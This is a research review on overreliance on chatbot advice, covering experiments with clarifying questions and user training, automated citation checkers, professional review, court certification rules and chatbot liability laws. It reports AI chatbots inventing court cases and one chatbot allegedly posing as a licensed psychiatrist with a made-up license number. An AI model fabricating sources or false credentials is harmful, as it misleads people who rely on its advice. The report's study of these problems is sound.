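Each of 180 people considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. A written brief listed the requirements, such as installation within a week. Half also answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves. Everyone then received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance so they could match people's preferences and still control the errors.

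| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the error in a written request | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they did not report trusting the assistant more.

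People accepted 60% of answers with an error in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan that respected this but had the lock arriving after two weeks. They could see that the chatbot had used their answer, and perhaps assumed that part needed no more checking.

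The questions revealed only preferences, because the brief already stated every requirement. They reduced later requests based on personal taste from 19% of answers to 11%. The study cannot show whether decisions improved overall, because the results had no consequences for anyone and a request for changes could reflect an error or a preference.

A question that gets a missing fact could be much more useful. If the chatbot had asked the shop owner who sets the worker's hours, it might have given the right answer. In Google's SymptomAI trial, asking patients for more information produced more accurate lists of possible causes. But people may check the improved answers less. If questions raise acceptance of wrong answers from 39% to 52%, as they did here, they must prevent at least a quarter of the wrong answers to keep the number of accepted errors from rising.

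A chatbot can also ask questions to make the user reason. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes a four-week study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 67 people judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. MIT News reports that guided questions from the AI were associated with better detection later, when people worked alone, although the questions may have slowed them down at first. One of the researchers called this "a trade-off between speed and effort", according to *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, from the MIT School of Architecture and Planning. The study used only about 50 news items. Also, someone with a single question about employment law may have no reason to spend weeks getting better at answering such questions.

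### Teaching people how AI fails

Training happens before the person asks anything, so it does not have to slow down each answer. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned their students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text and then solved the puzzles.

| | Short introduction | Text on how ChatGPT fails |
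|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected right answers | 19% | 37% |

Only the rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant. With 36 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real fall in overreliance, and Puppart and Aru cite an earlier study in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Still, their result fits the idea that people learn that AI makes mistakes but not how to recognize one. TRR 318, a German research center, similarly reports that in two image-classification experiments, telling people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

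More specific lessons can make people more selective, at least in their intentions. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Australian adults without university degrees to see a brief animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, images with the same messages, or neither. The analysis covered 592 people, all of whom had used ChatGPT.

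On a five-point scale, willingness to ask riskier questions, such as whether symptoms call for a doctor, averaged 3.12 without the lesson, 2.69 after the version with images and 2.42 after the animated version. Willingness to ask safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, hardly changed. Discouraging mainly the riskier questions is better than creating general distrust, but Ayre and colleagues measured only intentions and didn't track what people later asked. The lesson also taught people which questions to avoid without teaching them how to check an answer. Its list of risky questions reflected what ChatGPT could do by mid-2024, and such lists go out of date as models improve.

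A non-randomized study at a French school provides some evidence of a change in behavior. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop explained why chatbots give wrong or incomplete answers. Pupils then practiced judging whether a question gave the chatbot enough information, whether the answer met their goal, and what to ask next.

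Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in, and half of these questions left out something important. Trained pupils used 51.5% of the incomplete questions as written, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When trained pupils used an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Both groups used the complete questions about equally often.

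The trained pupils' final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the groups may have differed in ability. A test after two days also cannot show whether the habits lasted.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the role of a language model being trained rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, but trust in AI fell in both groups. The higher ratings may not mean that they would use AI better, because Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' opinions of their own AI knowledge and habits did not reliably predict their behaviour or their scores.

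### Teaching people to judge the subject

Someone who knows how chatbots fail can recognize that an answer about a drug may be wrong. To find the error, they need to know something about drugs, or at least how to judge a health claim. The best evidence that schools can teach this comes from research that did not involve AI.

*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three randomized trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and 11,344 students. Teachers in half of the schools attended a workshop and then gave ten 40-minute lessons on judging claims about health. Just after the lessons, the share of students who passed a test of these skills was 33 percentage points higher than in the other schools. A year later it was still 26 points higher.

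These effects are large and lasted far longer than any effect measured in the AI studies, though 27% of the students missed the second test. Only 53% of the students who had taken the lessons passed after a year, and passing required 9 right answers out of 18. The test measured how students judged written claims, not whether they would follow a chatbot's bad advice. General skills like these would help someone ask whether a treatment had been tested in a fair comparison, but would not help them notice that a dose was wrong.

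Ten lessons are realistic for a school, but not for a shop owner who needs an answer within days. Shorter lessons may help. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a randomized trial of a health podcast with 250 American parents. Those who heard it thought more critically about health claims than a control group and had stronger intentions to act accordingly. But people ask chatbots about so many subjects that nobody could train for all of them in advance.

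### Whether thinking helps people who lack the knowledge

Friction makes people think, but thinking may do little for someone who knows nothing relevant. The experiments support much of this objection. In the meal study, people without AI picked the right ingredient about half the time on the meals the AI got wrong. Participants knew something about which foods are high in carbohydrates, and friction helped them use it. When they also had to choose the best replacement, people without AI were right on only 18% of those meals, and friction raised the accuracy of people with AI from 3% to 9%.

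The Estonian puzzles show the same limit, that doubting a wrong answer does not always lead to the right one. Students rejected wrong answers from ChatGPT 69 times and then had to choose from four other options. On two of the puzzles, 19 of the 34 rejections led to the right answer. On the two harder puzzles, only 3 of 35 did, which is worse than guessing.

People who doubt an answer may still accept it. After their experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each error and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who said they had noticed nothing. People may misremember what they suspected, but the gap is very large. The errors in this study were also unusually easy to check, since the requirements were on the same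 screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, while only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a source.

Friction that only prompts more checking could therefore leave the shop owner worse off. In the earlier example, the owner's own checks did slightly more harm than good, and a 30-second wait would not change what the owner knows about employment law.

The objection is weaker when people have options besides picking another answer. Most of these experiments gave participants no credit for stopping instead of answering, but the owner could put off signing the contract or pay for an hour of advice. Friction could be worthwhile if it made the owner do either when the stakes were high, or if it drew attention to a fact the owner already knew, such as who sets the hours.

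None of the friction experiments compared people who knew the subject well with people who did not. Buçinca and colleagues compared people by how much they enjoy thinking, and Ghosh and colleagues accounted for thinking style and experience with AI, but none of these is the same as expertise. In the Australian training trial, the effect on riskier questions did not detectably depend on people's health literacy, but the trial tested what people would ask, not whether they could judge the answers. Researchers could test the role of expertise directly by teaching the relevant rules to half of the participants and then adding friction for half of each group.

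### Whether people would put up with it

Experiment participants have to complete the extra step to finish the study and get paid, but users of a commercial chatbot can switch it off, click through it or move to a competitor. None of these studies measured how often users do so. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist friction and products with it to attract fewer users.

People don't seem to mind every interruption. Those who answered the clarifying questions were more satisfied with the assistant, and few thought the questions took much extra effort. But the questions also led people to check its answers less. A company that chose interruptions by customer satisfaction could easily end up with ones that increase overreliance.

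Buçinca and colleagues propose using friction only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would annoy people less and make them less likely to reject correct advice. But the system would have to estimate when its answer is likely to be wrong and whether the user could do anything about it.

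## Checks made by someone other than the user

The shop owner may not know enough to catch an error, no matter how long the chatbot makes them pause. A program could check the answer instead, a professional could review it, or the law could give the company behind the chatbot a reason to prevent the error.

### Looking up citations automatically

Court citations suit an automatic check because a case either exists or it doesn't. Liu and colleagues, who measured how often ChatGPT invents cases, also built a checker that combines a language model with search tools. It handles an excerpt from a brief in five steps:

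1. The model lists each case the excerpt cites, any words quoted from it, and the point it is meant to support.
2. It looks up each reference in CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database.
3. If the reference leads to a case, the model compares the case's name with the name in the brief, then searches the decision for the quotation and the point.
4. If the reference leads nowhere, the model searches for the case in other ways, including on the web.
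5. It marks each item as correct, hallucinated or undecided, and flags the hallucinated ones.

For example, a CourtListener search found no match for a reference to *Walters v. Benedict College*, a real 2006 decision. The model then found the same reference in a court document online and accepted the case as real.

The team tested the checker on 390 passages. Most came from briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed, with errors inserted into half of them. The checker caught 84.4% of the errors when using GPT-5, while GPT-5 without the search tools caught 58.2%.

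| Error | Share the GPT-5 checker caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% |
| The quotation is slightly wrong | 95% |
| The case does not support the point | 83% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% |

The first result is weaker evidence than the second. Its invented references named series of law reports that don't exist, which made them easier to spot than an invented page in a real series would be. In the second result, both halves of each citation were real.

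GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, and only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, run with the Opus 4.8 model, was right in 76.1% of its flags but caught only 62.8% of the errors. In ordinary filings, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags would probably be false.

Some false alarms come from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. It returned no match for 132 of the real citations in the test, many of which used a commercial database's own numbering. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. A litigant who trusted such a flag might delete a citation to a real case.

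Even commercial legal databases can display fake cases. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both at first displayed the decision's text with links to the cases it cited, some of which were also fake. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both companies removed the text within days. They now put a warning on rulings that discuss suspected fakes.

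### Why misdescribed cases are harder

A program needs only a complete list of legal cases to check whether a case exists. Checking whether the case supports an argument is harder because the program has to compare the meaning of two texts, which may cover the same subject and use the same legal terms but reach different conclusions.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Verma gave each model a passage from a legal document and the text it cited, and asked whether the text supported the passage. The models detected 93% to 100% of the citations in which he had substituted an unrelated case. When he kept the right case but changed the page, they detected only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the right topic.

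Stricter instructions made the models catch more wrong pages but also reject more valid citations. The same tradeoff appeared between models. In briefs, GPT-4o caught 80% of wrong pages but wrongly flagged 51% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54% of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 5% of valid citations. In a brief with ten valid citations and one wrong page, GPT-4o would raise about five false alarms on average and miss the error about one time in five.

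These results probably understate how well models detect serious misdescriptions. A wrong page number may be a slip in an otherwise sound argument. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample also sometimes disagreed with Verma's labels. Liu and colleagues' checker caught 83% of misdescribed cases, perhaps because the team had changed the claims themselves, so a decision could plainly contradict them.

If a check finds that a cited case doesn't exist, a litigant can leave the case out. A report that the case may not support the argument is much less useful to someone who cannot read the case and decide. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts could run the checks themselves and flag problems at or before filing, and that AI companies could build checks into their free chatbots. Checks in the chatbots would reach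 people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, and would give them time to fix the draft.

#### Tax, medicine and software

The same approach could work in other fields where a program can compare the answer with something reliable. The examples below come from errors described earlier.

| Field | What a program could check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and savings | Whether an ISA payment exceeds the £20,000 allowance | A second ISA that the user forgot to mention |
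| Medicine | Whether a starting dose matches the official instructions | A blood test that the answer should have recommended |
| Software | Whether a database has an access rule | A rule that lets everyone in |

Lovable's security scan already performed the software check and had the weakness listed in the last column. In each field, a program can check a stated fact much more easily than it can detect a missing one. A program could confirm that the statute cited in the shop owner's contractor advice exists, but it would have to obtain information about who sets the worker's hours to detect that the advice is wrong.

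### Review by a professional

A professional can check an AI's answer without taking over the whole problem. In limited-scope legal help, for example, a lawyer handles one part of a case, such as reading a complaint before the client files it. An accountant can review a single tax question, and a pharmacist can check a dose against the other medicines a person takes.

Limited help can be cheap enough to be worth buying when a full review is not. At the earlier fee of $300, a review was worthwhile only if a wrong answer would cost more than about $3,430. At $100, that threshold falls to about $1,210, so the fee would be justified for the owner's question, where a wrong answer would cost $2,000. This assumes that the cheaper review is just as accurate, which is unlikely if the lawyer reads only the chatbot's answer, because the advice about contractors may look sound to someone who doesn't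 know how the shop operates.

An AI draft doesn't necessarily save the reviewer time. The documents that ChatGPT wrote for Liu and colleagues contained about 11 citations on average. A lawyer can confirm that all 11 cases exist in 11 minutes if each lookup takes one minute. But a proper check involves reading the relevant part of each decision, which would take nearly two hours at ten minutes per case. A lawyer writing the document without AI might have cited fewer cases, or ones they already knew. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document than early models did, and that those cases are less famous.

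Reviewers can also miss things. Many lawyers whom courts have penalized for fake citations signed the filings without checking them, and the doctors in the NOHARM study often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. A review is much less useful if the professional trusts the draft as readily as the client did.

Some states now require professionals to review AI output. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), Colorado and Maine require therapists to review AI-generated treatment plans before using them. Texas requires behavior analysts to personally check all AI-assisted treatment materials and record the check. These rules make a named person responsible, but a record of a review doesn't show how carefully anyone read the material.

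Utah has moved in the other direction with a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, partly because nobody had consulted the board before the launch.

### Asking litigants to certify their citations

Courts have also tried to make people check the documents they file. Some require filers to disclose that they used AI, while others require them to certify that the contents are accurate. Disclosure helps judges decide where to look more closely, but it doesn't correct errors, and it draws suspicion to people who used AI carefully.

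By early 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits had adopted their own versions of these requirements. The Supreme Court of Florida replaced them with one statewide rule, effective June 15, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." Local courts may no longer require disclosure of AI use. If a citation is false, a judge can impose penalties from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond.

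The rule adds little for lawyers. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" to see the requirement in writing, because lawyers should obviously rely on real cases.

The new clause is demanding for self-represented litigants. Elsewhere in the same rule, signers state that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of" their knowledge and belief. The new clause has no such qualification, so someone who honestly believes an invented case is real has still made a false representation. Judges may impose sanctions but don't have to.

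The usual objection to certification, that it asks people to vouch for something they cannot judge, is only partly true of Florida's rule. For most cases, a litigant can use a free lookup to check whether the case exists, and it seems reasonable to ask for this if the court explains how. It is less reasonable to expect the same person to know whether a decision supports a legal argument. The rule's phrase "accurately cited" might or might not require that.

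Courts often don't explain the risk of AI errors to people who represent themselves. Liu and colleagues note that New Jersey's December 2024 guide for self-represented litigants, for example, does not mention AI. They recommend that such guides explain the risk, the possible penalties and how to check AI's answers. Canadian courts can more easily expect litigants to check, because CanLII, a free public database, covers every jurisdiction in the country.

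The available counts of fake citations cannot show whether certification reduces errors. Known cases kept growing through years of sanctions, but they might have grown faster without them. The recent fall in Charlotin's database began before Florida's rule could have had much effect, and he attributes it mainly to better AI. Florida's rules varied by circuit before June 2026, so researchers could compare error rates from that period in circuits with and without a certification requirement. They would need to check a sample of all filings, not just those in which a judge had noticed a problem.

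### Making the company pay

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known decision to make a company pay for its chatbot's mistake. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied on time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

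In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected this argument because the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. The tribunal also rejected what it took to be a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

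Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it gave misleading information through lack of care, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. (The ticket prices listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so the award appears to be slightly too low.)

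This reasoning means customers don't have to catch errors in what a company says about its own policies. It doesn't settle who pays when a general-purpose chatbot misstates the law. As Business Law Today notes, the ruling came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the tribunal never decided whether suitable terms, like those in OpenAI's disclaimer about health uses, would have protected the airline.

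Moffatt also had unusually good evidence: a screenshot of the answer, a published policy that contradicted it, and a loss that was easy to calculate. Most importantly, the airline's refusal revealed the error. A shop owner who never learns that the pricing advice was bad cannot sue over it. Liability can still protect such users if it leads companies to fix errors before anyone complains, but companies have less reason to fix errors that customers rarely discover.

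### Rules for chatbots that give advice

In the European Union, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. This duty comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video had an extension to December 2, as Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes.

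Article 50 could help someone who mistakes a chatbot for a human adviser. It does little about overreliance by people who already know that ChatGPT is an AI, because it doesn't require the answers to be correct.

American states' chatbot laws are mostly similar disclosure rules and limits on mental health chatbots. Manatt Health counted eight chatbot laws in seven states by mid-2026. Three of them forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) that five states went further that year and restricted AI therapy itself, joining Illinois and Nevada. Maine, for example, now treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice.

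Pennsylvania is testing whether existing licensing law covers chatbots. In May 2026, it sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for practicing medicine without a license. The state alleges that one of the company's chatbots claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up license number. Because the case rests on licensing law, the state doesn't have to show that the chatbot harmed a patient.

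A New York bill would go much further by letting people sue over the advice itself. Dechert, a law firm, described a version that barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed person may give. Users could sue for their actual losses, and telling them they were talking to AI would not protect the company. The bill reached the Senate floor in March 2026 but went to the Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and has not become law.

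*New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) reports that the bill would cover whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying model. A small clinic that put a chatbot on its website could therefore be liable for an error it could not recognize, while the developer that only licensed the model would not be.

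#### Whether to limit the advice

In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, the bill's sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues from fairness. A person who poses as a doctor and makes someone ill with bad advice is criminally liable, and she wants the same standard for chatbots that claim a license. A broader argument is that licensing protects clients who cannot evaluate professional advice, and they are no better at evaluating it when it comes from a chatbot. The company can test its chatbot on thousands of questions, while each user sees only a few answers.

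Critics accept the point about false credentials but object that the bill covers much more. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends and unlicensed practice begins. In *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*, Clark (2026) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, says the bill would stop chatbots from giving basic information. The association's members have an interest in avoiding lawsuits, but the law firm Perkins Coie, in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, also thinks the bill could lead companies to restrict or abandon legal and health chatbots.

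Companies might do this even where a chatbot does more good than harm. In the earlier invented example, 100 owners who followed the chatbot made 15 mistakes and would have made 40 by guessing. A liable company would pay for the 15 but receive nothing for the 25 it prevented. Its safest course would be to tell all 100 owners to consult a lawyer, which doesn't help those who cannot afford one. Almost a third of people with a legal problem in England and Wales already get no professional support.

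The loss would be smaller where people have another good source. In the British health trial, people who used search engines and the NHS website instead of a chatbot chose the right care about as often as those with a chatbot. But someone with an unusual tenancy problem may not find a free guide that covers it.

A ban on false credentials avoids this trade-off, because a chatbot can give the same information without claiming to be a psychiatrist. Holding companies to what their chatbots say about company prices and policies also takes little away from users, since a company can check those answers against its own records. A general ban on legal or medical advice is much harder to justify, unless the people who would lose that advice can get help at least as good elsewhere.
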